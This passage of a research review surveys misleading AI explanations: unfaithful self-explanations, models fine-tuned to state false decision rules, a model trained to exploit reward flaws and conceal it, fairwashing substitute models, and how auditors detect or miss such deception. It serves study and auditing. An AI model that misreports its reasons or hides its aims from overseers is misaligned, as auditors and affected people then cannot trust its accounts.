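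Neither check distinguishes mentioning a word from disclosing that it affected the answer. In one of the paper's examples, adding the odd word "tutorially" changed Llama's answer to a question about someone giving directions. The trained model's explanation included the word, but only to say that the person would not worry about being organised in that way. It received the full reward without disclosing the word's effect on the answer. In another example, "smilingly" changed Qwen's answer from "yes" to "maybe". That explanation cited the smiling as a new element that the original text didn't support, which is a real disclosure, but it received the same reward as the first.

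It is also unclear what the scores measure. Before training, Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions were influential, and they did not update the labels as the model changed. The paper gives two accounts of the final evaluation, one based on the trained model's decisions and one based on the decisions from before training. If the second account is right, the scores measure how well the trained model describes the decisions it made before training.

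A separate experiment suggests that detecting an influence and reporting it are different skills. The researchers fine-tuned the models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an inserted word had changed their decision, and the models got much better at this on familiar data. However, they still failed to name the influential words in their explanations, and often wrote that these words had not affected the decision.

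### Whether self-explanations help to predict a model

Without special training, these two models disclosed almost nothing about the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, when they tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

In one of their tasks, a language model reads a patient's record, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then sees the record of a similar patient and predicts the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the predictor's accuracies without and with the explanation, the normalised gain is

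$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent has a gain of one third, because it removes a third of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven datasets on topics such as diabetes, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Except in the moral dilemmas, both cases were real records, which avoids the odd sentences that random insertions produce. Averaged over five predictors, every model's explanations helped, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent.

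But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. The smallest models had the highest rates, while larger ones were mostly between 6 and 9 per cent. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

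Much of the explanations' predictive value doesn't depend on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Gains fell from between 30 and 36 per cent to between 28 and 33 per cent, so the other models' explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The models' own explanations kept an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in all five families. This advantage is the better evidence that models can report something about themselves that other models can't infer.

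An explanation can also improve predictions without being true, as a letter that gave income would if income and postcode were correlated.

These results are compatible with the low scores in the hint experiments. A patient's age or chest pain is an obvious thing to mention when explaining a diagnosis, but a random adverb or a teacher's opinion isn't, even when it changed the answer. This suggests that self-explanations are most reliable when the real reason is also the respectable one. The gain was lowest for the moral dilemmas, at 6 per cent, and highest for diabetes, at 43 per cent. However, explanations of income predictions were more misleading when the two people differed in education, but not when they differed in sex, race or age.

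Mayne and colleagues stress that the gain is an average and that some models had no measurable gain on some datasets. Their models also had no clear incentive to hide anything.

### Models trained to explain themselves falsely

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained some models to misreport their reasons, so that they could compare explanations with a known truth. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, to make yes/no decisions from ten named fields. Each copy learned a random decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A third of the copies also learned to state the real rule, a third learned to state a false rule based on entirely different fields, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

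An automated auditor saw ten inputs with the model's decisions. One language model, GPT-5.1, wrote down its best guess at the rule, and another, GPT-4.1, applied that guess to 90 further inputs. In some runs the auditor also got the model's own explanations, a gradient score for each field, or the output of one of four other interpretability tools:

- **Relevance patching (RelP)** gives each field a relevance score.
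- **The logit lens** translates the model's internal state at each layer into the words it would predict from there.
- **Sparse autoencoders** break an internal state into many features that researchers can label.
- **Circuit tracing** maps which internal features influence which others.

The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions that the auditor predicted correctly, with margins of error of about 2 points.

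| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Trained to explain truthfully | Trained to explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

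True explanations helped the auditor more than any tool did. False explanations were slightly worse than no explanation and made the auditor more likely to name the wrong fields. RelP and gradients helped in all three conditions, but the other tools did not reliably improve on giving the auditor only the ten decisions.

Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether the field was part of the planted rule. The share was 56 per cent for RelP, 19 per cent for gradients and 2 per cent for the logit lens. For the logit lens, 47 per cent of the variation depended on which field was being scored. The logit lens therefore mostly detected that the model had read a field called "colour", whether or not colour affected the decision.

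They also proved a limit on what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output and $Y$ the decision on a new input $X$. Adding $W$ raises the best possible accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ beyond what the auditor already has. If the explanation already gives the rule, there is little left for a tool to reveal. An evaluation that doesn't control for this can credit a tool with information that the auditor could have got by asking the model.

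Internal access helped only modestly in this experiment. A simple program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten decisions predicted 78.5 per cent of the decisions made by models that gave false explanations, almost the same as RelP, although the program had the advantage of being designed for rules that were trees. With rules that used four fields, every method scored between 57 and 61 per cent. An automated research agent spent about 25 hours trying to improve the auditor and gained only 1 to 2 points over RelP.

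The models that gave false explanations had been trained to falsify only their text, not their gradients. Heo and colleagues successfully trained image networks to falsify their gradients. The experiment therefore shows that gradients can help when a model's text is false, but not that they would still help if the model's owner had falsified them too.

### What tests of behaviour cannot separate

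Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can edit this text to see whether the answer changes. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, prove a limit on such tests. Let $R(M)$ be the complete record of how model $M$ responds to a chosen set of edits, and let a detector calculate its score $g(R(M))$ from that record alone. If a model that uses its written reasoning and a model whose reasoning is only decoration have the same record, then

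$$g(R(M_{\text{faithful}})) = g(R(M_{\text{decorative}}))$$

The proof takes one step, because the same record must give the same score. Neither a more powerful detector nor more data from the same edits would help.

Suppose two loan models both write "income is too low" and then refuse an applicant. One bases its decision on that sentence, while the other decides to refuse before it writes anything. If an auditor only rephrases the sentence, both models still refuse, and the auditor can't tell them apart. If the auditor changes the sentence to "income is high", the first model may approve the loan while the second still refuses. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to a given set of edits. Mohammad and colleagues say that either a richer set or access to internal states could distinguish the two models. But an auditor can never be sure of having tried an edit that would distinguish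 them.

They also tested whether a model's internal states help detect unfaithful reasoning in practice. Their detector, SIFT, tracks how these states change from layer to layer and from step to step as the model writes. The table compares SIFT with a detector that uses only responses to edited reasoning and one that reads the final layer. Each score is the probability that the detector ranks a faithful piece of reasoning above an unfaithful one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

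| Detector | Familiar data | New subject | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to edits | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Final-layer states | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The detectors with internal access did worse on familiar data but lost less accuracy on new data. Their scores on new data are still too low for an auditor to rely on in a single case. SIFT also gave no verdict on 51 per cent of the reasoning it was given. On a combined measure of stability, sensitivity and coverage, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.71 for an average of four copies of a simpler detector.

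A detector with access to a model's internals still needs training examples labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers either ask experts to judge the reasoning or construct examples where the label is known, for instance by planting a cue that decides the model's answer but goes unmentioned in its reasoning. A detector trained on planted cues may learn to recognise those and miss other kinds of unfaithfulness.

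Another approach is to translate a model's internal states into English. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, do this with two modified copies of the model. One copy describes an internal state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that this tests whether a description identifies the state, not whether it is true. In their hypothetical example, a state is active on words like "sorry", and its description mentions this but adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to rebuild the state, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without making the reconstruction less accurate.

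An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly supports the objection. They removed individual claims about the input from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, but false claims close to the truth also contributed more than unrelated false ones. The experiment did not cover claims about the model's own reasoning, which an auditor would most want to check.

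Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that change a model's internal state and observe the output. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas. They replaced it with one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A false account of the feature would probably have led them to predict the wrong change.

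The English descriptions have still proved useful as leads. In one test, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and conceal this, and an automated auditor used the descriptions to find the model's hidden aim without access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. This is often possible for ordinary behaviour, but Šekrst and Geld point out that for a hidden aim in a working model there may be nothing to compare the description with. Changing the internal state being described can show that it affects the output, but several descriptions may predict the same effect. For example, a state described as "the model believes this is a test" might only register that the prompt looks artificial, and both descriptions predict that the state will weaken when the prompt becomes more realistic.

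## Studies of users, auditors and working systems

The harm a misleading explanation does depends largely on who would notice it. A bank's loan officers see explanations next to the decisions, a refused applicant sees a single letter, and an auditor may see thousands of cases but not the model. Researchers have run experiments on people in roughly the loan officers' position. For auditors, they have mostly calculated how many cases an auditor would need to detect a misleading explanation.

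### Law students and a biased bail model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether an explanation could persuade people with legal training to trust a model they would otherwise reject. In the United States, judges decide whether defendants must await trial in jail, and a model can help by predicting who will flee or commit another crime. The researchers had records of about 32,000 released defendants, with 37 features each.

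The researchers first asked 47 law students which features a model should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two features. It was a set of if-then rules, so people could read it directly, and it was 83 per cent accurate.

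They also wrote three explanations of this model, each a simpler-looking set of rules that reproduced more than 97 per cent of its decisions. Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
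|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people (9.1 per cent is one person in 11). The difference between 9 and 88 per cent is still too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between 70 and 88 per cent is one or two students.

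The students' written comments show that they sensibly checked the explanations for race and gender, but the third explanation was designed to pass that check. A warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes didn't keep them from being misled. The agreement figures couldn't help either, because the explanation that hid race matched the model almost as well as the one that revealed it.

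Six other students used a tool that let them ask questions about the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. The sample was very small, and the tool's answers were truthful. If a bank ran the tool, it could falsify those answers too.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

The bail explanations misreported how the model decided, but an explanation can also make a false decision look right. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) tested this with film reviews in *Deceptive AI Explanations*. A network labelled each review positive or negative, and Grad-CAM highlighted the words that supported the label. In half of the conditions, the researchers reversed the label and highlighted the words that supported the new label. A mostly favourable review could therefore appear as "negative", with its few complaints highlighted.

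The study recruited 200 people online and kept 140 after removing those who answered too fast or gave the same answer every time. Each person rated 25 labels, which gave 3,500 answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that the label was correct averaged 3.74 for the network's real labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but tiny.

This is partly because the network was only 87 per cent accurate, so some of its real labels were wrong and some reversed labels were right. If it was equally accurate on these reviews, the difference between correct and incorrect labels would be about 0.16/0.74, or 0.22 points, which is still small. But nobody rated the labels without highlights. The participants may have accepted wrong labels because of the highlighted words, or because they were paid by the task and tended to agree with whatever they saw.

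In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) ran a larger experiment with explanations written by a language model. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 multiple-choice questions from a standard test of academic and professional knowledge. For 10 questions, the AI gave the correct answer and a valid explanation. For the other 30, it gave a wrong answer and argued for it in the same style. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on, such as the explanation or their own knowledge.

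The explanations varied in type of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, which gave 126 combinations. Before the experiment, the researchers had other language models rate the explanations and discarded those rated least trustworthy, as a competent attacker would.

| Trials | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Participant credited the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
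| Participant credited their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the second row, where trust is almost the same for wrong and correct answers. But that row covers only the roughly 65 per cent of trials in which people credited the explanation. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would often have credited their own knowledge instead, which excluded that trial from the row. Over all trials, trust was about 0.37 points lower for wrong answers, so people noticed something, but the difference is small on a seven-point scale.

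The other rows show that wrong answers lowered trust by 1.29 points on easy questions. On hard questions, and in medicine and business, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. An assistant would be most useful in these areas, but they are also where people find it hardest to check the answer. A loan officer who can't tell whether an unusual application is sound is probably in a similar position.

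The fall in trust for wrong answers varied with education and age. It was 0.56 to 0.59 points among people with bachelor's or master's degrees, but only 0.19 among those with less formal education. It was 0.14 among people aged 18 to 24 and 1.07 among those over 65, although the oldest group was small.

Fan and colleagues also describe people with strong initial trust in AI as especially vulnerable, but this depends on the measure. These people rated wrong answers higher than other groups did, at 4.61 on average, but they rated correct answers 5.78, so they also distinguished between the two better than most.

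The most persuasive explanations resembled an expert's, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse. The exact ranking of the 126 combinations is less certain. If the trials were evenly spread, each combination had only about 16 ratings for correct answers, so some may have ranked near the top or bottom by chance.

Repeated exposure had little effect. Trust fell by 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 over the whole session. The researchers also report that trust dropped to about 2 after ten "detected" attacks in a row, but they counted an attack as detected whenever a participant rated it 1 to 3. Someone who has just given ten low ratings will probably give another, whether or not they have learned anything.

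Like the film-review study, this experiment never showed participants wrong answers without explanations. It therefore shows that people often trust well-argued wrong answers, but not how much the arguments increased that trust. In addition, three quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than anyone would tolerate from a real assistant. Users may be less suspicious of a system that is usually right.

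### Fairwashing with a substitute model

Unlike the law students, an auditor can compare an explanation with many of the model's decisions. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea of fairwashing in *Fairwashing*, where they asked how well a fair-looking explanation would survive that comparison. In their main scenario, a group of people who were refused demands an explanation, and the company gives them a short list of rules that supposedly summarises its model.

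Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists with a low value of

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Disagreement is the share of people in the group for whom the rules and the model give different decisions. Unfairness is the difference between the approval rates of two groups, such as men and women. $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the weights given to fairness and brevity. The company enumerates 50 such rule lists and picks the most convenient one.

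The researchers considered only rule lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, and chose the one that agreed best with it. The table gives the results for a model that predicts high incomes from census records and one that predicts reoffending.

| Model | Agreement of the substitute | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
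| Reoffending | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

The substitute model for predicting reoffending gets a quarter of the decisions wrong, so an auditor might well reject it. The substitute for predicting income is more convincing. An auditing tool that ranked features by importance put gender second for the original income model and last for its substitute.

A substitute can hide much of a gap in approval rates and still agree with the model on most decisions. Suppose the bank gets 1,000 applications, half from men and half from women, and approves 300 men (60 per cent) and 200 women (40 per cent). A substitute that makes the same decisions but approves 50 more women halves the gap, yet it agrees with the model on 950 applications, or 95 per cent. In general, if a group makes up a share $p$ of applicants and its approval rate is lower by $\Delta$, removing the whole gap requires changing only a share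 $p\Delta$ of all decisions.

Lakkaraju and Bastani proved a related result about when a good substitute exists. Let $L$ be the disagreement between the model and its best unrestricted explanation. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the disagreement between the model and the best model that avoids the prohibited features, and let $\varepsilon_A$ be the accuracy lost by also keeping those features out of an explanation of that second model. Then some acceptable-looking explanation disagrees with the original model on at most

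$$L + 2\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_A$$

of cases. With values of 1, 2 and 0.5 per cent, for example, the limit is 5.5 per cent. $\varepsilon_R$ is small when the other features reveal the prohibited ones, as a postcode may reveal race.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested how closely a substitute model, offered as an explanation, can match the original model while being fairer. They used four datasets, four kinds of model and four definitions of fairness. Substitutes less than half as unfair as the original agreed with it on more than 92 per cent of cases for census incomes, 96 per cent for bank marketing, 90 per cent for credit-card defaults and 81 per cent for reoffending. The credit-card result is weak evidence because the original models had unfairness gaps of only 0.01 to 0.04, so there was little unfairness to hide.

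An auditor could try to catch the company by checking the rules on people the company hadn't prepared for. This mostly failed, because the substitutes did about equally well on new people from the same data. They also matched models they weren't built for. One substitute agreed with its original neural network on 95 per cent of cases and with three other kinds of model on 93 to 95 per cent, so a company could update its model and keep giving out the old explanation.

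Measuring agreement separately for each group might work better. In the bank example, the substitute matches every decision about men but only 90 per cent of decisions about women, and every error involves a woman who was refused but whom the rules would approve. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest looking for such patterns but didn't test the idea.

Explaining one refusal is even easier. In their 2019 paper, Aïvodji and colleagues also built a separate rule list for each refused woman or black defendant. Each list only had to match the model's decision for that one person while treating similar people fairly. When they gave fairness a high weight, they found a list for each of these people in both datasets. These conditions are easy to meet, because a rule that refuses everyone similar to the applicant satisfies both.

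A company may not need a special algorithm to manipulate explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that different explanation methods often disagree, which lets a provider choose among them. Its example is a bank that favours one demographic group. A refused applicant might have been approved either with double the income or as a member of the favoured group, and the bank could tell them only about the income.

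### Whether one explanation can be checked

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, proved that nobody can expose a false reason from a single decision and its explanation. They compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it is because of their shoes. A person turned away can confirm that they are wearing those shoes, but not that everyone else wearing them gets the same answer.

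An automated service can systematically hide its use of a prohibited feature. It makes its real decision using that feature, then constructs a second model that uses only permitted features and gives the same decision for the person concerned. It explains the second model instead of the first. Such a model always exists because it only has to match one decision. For yes/no decisions, exactly half of all possible models that use only permitted features give the same decision.

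Le Merrer and Trédan show how to build a misleading explanation from a decision tree. Suppose a tree first checks whether the applicant is over 60 and then checks income. To explain a decision to a particular applicant, the service deletes the age check and keeps the branch that this applicant would have followed. The remaining tree looks normal, uses only income, and gives this applicant the same decision as the original tree.

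The service has to construct different second models for different people, which can reveal the deception. If two applicants are identical in every permitted feature but get different decisions, no model that uses only permitted features could have produced both. Le Merrer and Trédan call these two applicants an incoherent pair.

They estimated how long it would take to find one, using 30 neural networks trained on the German Credit data. Four features counted as prohibited. They took 50 real profiles and replaced the prohibited features of each with those of the others, then checked whether the decision changed. If a share $p$ of pairs is incoherent, the number of pairs needed to find at least one with 99 per cent probability is

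$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Feature replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs for 99% | Pairs for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Foreign worker | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four together | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

The paper gives 160 to 2,555 as the number of pairs needed for 99 per cent confidence, but those figures match 99.9 per cent. It also swaps the figures for employment and age.

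A regulator could test this many pairs, but a single refused applicant could not. The number needed depends on how much the model discriminates. The experiment used ordinary networks that relied only slightly on the four features. If changing a prohibited feature altered 20 per cent of decisions, 21 pairs would be enough.

Getting real decisions from the service is harder. A bank can limit how many applications one person submits, or return harmless decisions for applications that look artificial, as scaffolding does with the inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. Finding no incoherent pairs also doesn't prove that none exist. The method can't detect a permitted proxy either. If the bank may use postcodes, and uses them to exclude an ethnic group, two applicants with the same permitted features will always get the same decision, so the auditor will find no incoherent pair.

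### How many cases an auditor needs

An auditor who can't submit made-up applications may still collect real decisions and explanations, perhaps from applicants who share the letters they received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many decisions and explanations the auditor would need.

They treat an explanation of case $x$ as a region $R_x$ around it and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model $f$ within that region. For example, a letter might claim that the bank refuses everyone who earns under 30,000 and owes more than 10,000. The explanation's error is the share of real cases in the region for which the rule is wrong:

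$$L(x) = \Pr_{x'}\bigl[g_x(x') \ne f(x') \,\big|\, x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

The auditor picks a tolerance $\gamma$ and tries to estimate what share of explanations have an error of at least $\gamma$.

To check a letter, the auditor needs decisions about other people the letter covers. If it covers a tenth of all applicants, a random sample of 100 will include about ten of them. If it covers one applicant in a million, the auditor needs a random sample of about 10 million to find ten.

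Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the smallest share covered by any explanation its locality, $\lambda$. They describe an auditing method that needs at most about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, leaving out constants and logarithms, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the accuracy the auditor wants. They also prove that no auditor can do much better in the worst case. For any method there is some model and explainer on which it fails at least a third of the time unless the number of cases grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. The auditor can't avoid this by pooling a few cases from each of many regions, because the proof constructs models for which a few cases per region reveal nothing at all.

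Locality can be very small when there are many features. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the middle sphere is in a different class from the other two. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere then either has an error of at least 1/6 or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. That limit is one case in 81 with five features and about one in 1.2 billion with twenty. The example is artificial, and they don't measure the locality of explanations in real systems. They argue more informally that a heatmap for one photograph would give almost no useful information about any other.

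Anchors, a method that gives a rule and tries to make it cover as many cases as possible, is considered auditable when there are few features, as on a simple loan form. A regulator could therefore ask lenders for explanations that cover a stated share of applicants, although the rules would have to be cruder.

SHAP doesn't fit the framework and is harder to audit this way, because a SHAP score doesn't come with a region or a rule that other cases could contradict.

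The result also assumes that the cases arrive at random. Le Merrer and Trédan's auditor could choose which queries to make, so needed only hundreds. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model than decisions and explanations alone. They add that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient, since an explanation can match the model's decisions and still mislead. A fairwashed rule list that agrees with the model on 95 per cent of cases would mislead in this way.

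Schneider and colleagues tried to work around the lack of access to the model by building substitute models. Their auditor trains 35 networks on the same inputs and reported decisions, explains them all with Grad-CAM, and checks whether the company's explanations are unusually far from the average. The method detected even small omissions when the company had removed certain words from its explanations. When the company instead multiplied each score by a random factor between $1-k$ and $1+k$, the method caught every case only once $k$ reached 0.8, which allows scores to be wrong by up to 80 per cent.

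If an honest score is $a$ and the stand-ins' average is $m$, the expected squared distance rises from $(a-m)^2$ to

$$(a-m)^2 + \frac{a^2k^2}{3}$$

Dishonesty is hard to detect when honest models already disagree substantially with each other. Strongly correlated features cause this disagreement and also make fairwashing easier. The auditor also has to guess roughly what kind of network the company uses.

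Schneider and colleagues also proved that some lies are undetectable without knowledge of the subject. If a company consistently calls cats "dogs" and explains them as dogs, its decisions and explanations are fully consistent, so comparing them does not expose the lie.

### Explanations in security software

Security analysts use explanations to decide which alerts to investigate, which gives attackers a reason to interfere with those explanations. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested SHAP explanations on four datasets of phishing addresses and network traffic. They attacked random forests and models built with XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program.

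One attack, called ZOO, changes each feature slightly to see which way the output moves. This barely works on XGBoost, whose output stays flat until a feature crosses a threshold, so the attack makes almost random changes. On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy averaged 0.980 under ZOO, almost the same as with no attack. A different attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, cut accuracy to 0.362, so a company that tested only with ZOO would wrongly think its detector was safe.

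The explanations changed even when ZOO left the predictions alone. To measure this, Rajhans and Khawarev define an explainability stability index. Let $D(\epsilon)$ be the average change in the SHAP scores when the attacker may move each feature by up to $\epsilon$:

$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \frac{D(\epsilon)}{D(\epsilon_{\max})}\,d\epsilon$$

XGBoost scored 0.06 to 0.16 under ZOO, and random forests scored 0.14 to 0.29. The index runs from 0 to 1, but it divides each change by the largest one, so a low score doesn't show that an explanation changed much. An explanation whose scores all moved by 0.001 at the smallest step and then stayed there would get nearly the lowest possible value, while one whose scores drifted steadily to a completely different answer would get 0.5.

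With the experiment's ten values of $\epsilon$ and the usual approximation of the integral, a change that never shrinks can score no lower than 0.056. XGBoost's lowest score therefore means that nearly all of the change happened at the first step, so an attacker gains little from larger alterations. Determining whether an analyst would have read the alert differently would require the size of the change or the new ranking of features. Rajhans and Khawarev advise against using the index to compare magnitudes between models.

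The attacks are also somewhat unrealistic. Each phishing feature, such as whether an address contains a certain symbol, takes only two or three values, but the attacks changed the features by fractions of a standard deviation. No real web address has the resulting values, so these are off-data inputs.

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker tries to change the explanation arbitrarily without affecting the prediction. It reports the share of predictions that stayed the same and the similarity between the old and new explanations. Neither measure is informative alone. For example, an attack that did nothing would score perfectly on the first because it would preserve every prediction. Even together, the two measure only stability, and the paper notes that its results don't establish robustness against adaptive attacks, which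 are designed with knowledge of the defence.

### Field cases and ordinary change

In all the experiments above, the researchers created the misleading explanations or altered inputs themselves. The results show what a company or attacker could do, but not how often anyone does it.

Facebook users can press a button to find out why they are seeing an advertisement. Andreou and colleagues, cited by Le Merrer and Trédan, examined these explanations and found that they were "incomplete" and "can be misleading". They observed up to 893 features in use for placing advertisements, so any short explanation would have to leave most of them out. These findings are some evidence that a working system can give misleading explanations, but not that Facebook intended to mislead anyone. Andreou and colleagues only suggested that a malicious provider could use such gaps to hide its true reasons.

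Explanations can also become misleading because the world changes, even if the model stays the same and nobody tampers with anything. Suppose a bank keeps using an old reference sample for SHAP, and its model's score rises by 1 point for every 1,000 of income. If the average income in the sample is 35,000, an applicant who earns 30,000 gets a SHAP value of −5 for income. If average income has since risen to 40,000, an up-to-date sample would give −10. With the old sample, another feature with a value of −7 would appear to matter more than income.

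Changes in the data might sometimes expose a fairwashed explanation. If a substitute rule uses income in place of postcode, it matches the model's decisions only while the two stay correlated. Aïvodji and colleagues tested their substitute rules on new people drawn at random from the same datasets, so their results don't show what happens when such a correlation weakens.

### What the law requires of an explanation

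Aïvodji and colleagues argued in 2019 that European data-protection law called for explanations of automated decisions without specifying what makes an explanation valid, so a dishonest company could comply by giving a misleading one.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that significantly affect people and rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems for assessing creditworthiness. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. An explanation that got those elements wrong would hardly be meaningful, so the article arguably requires some faithfulness, but it doesn't mention accuracy or set a test for it.

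Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The new date for uses such as credit scoring is 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, a refused applicant may not be able to rely on it before then.

US credit law is stricter about whether the stated reasons are true. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons, straight away or on request. According to the official commentary, these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit any principal reason. A bank that refused someone because of their postcode but blamed their income would break this rule, even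 if its explanation was stable and plausible.

However, the commentary leaves lenders some choice about which factors count as the principal ones. For a scoring system, a lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 40 points for income and 20 for time in their current job. People who only just passed averaged 55 and 30, so compared with them, the applicant's largest shortfall is in income. All applicants averaged 60 and 45, so compared with them, the largest shortfall is in time in the job. Under the rule, the lender could give either as the main reason and the notice would be accurate.

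## Defences tested by experiment

A lender that wants to give accurate reasons in its refusal letters needs explanations that stay accurate when someone tries to manipulate them. It can train the model so that its explanations are harder to manipulate, change the method that computes them, or look for signs of tampering. Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate over whether to fix the explanation methods or the models.

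A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was weak. Noppel found that an attack could often fail even on image networks with no defence. The attacker wanted a wrong prediction together with a Grad-CAM heatmap in the shape of a square. The obvious method, pushing the network as far as possible from the correct class, produced the square on only 23 per cent of images because the prediction term outweighed the explanation term. Steering the network towards the most likely wrong class produced it on 99 per cent. The heatmaps also took at least 200 steps to settle, long after the predictions had changed. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, and enough time for it to run.

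### Penalising changes in the explanation

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, trained networks to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\ell(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \bigl\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')\bigr\|_1\Bigr]$$

The first term, $\ell$, is the usual classification loss for a network with weights $\theta$. In the second, $x'$ is the worst input an attacker could choose within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')$ uses integrated gradients to divide the change in loss between $x$ and $x'$ among the features, and the bars add up the absolute values of these contributions. $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

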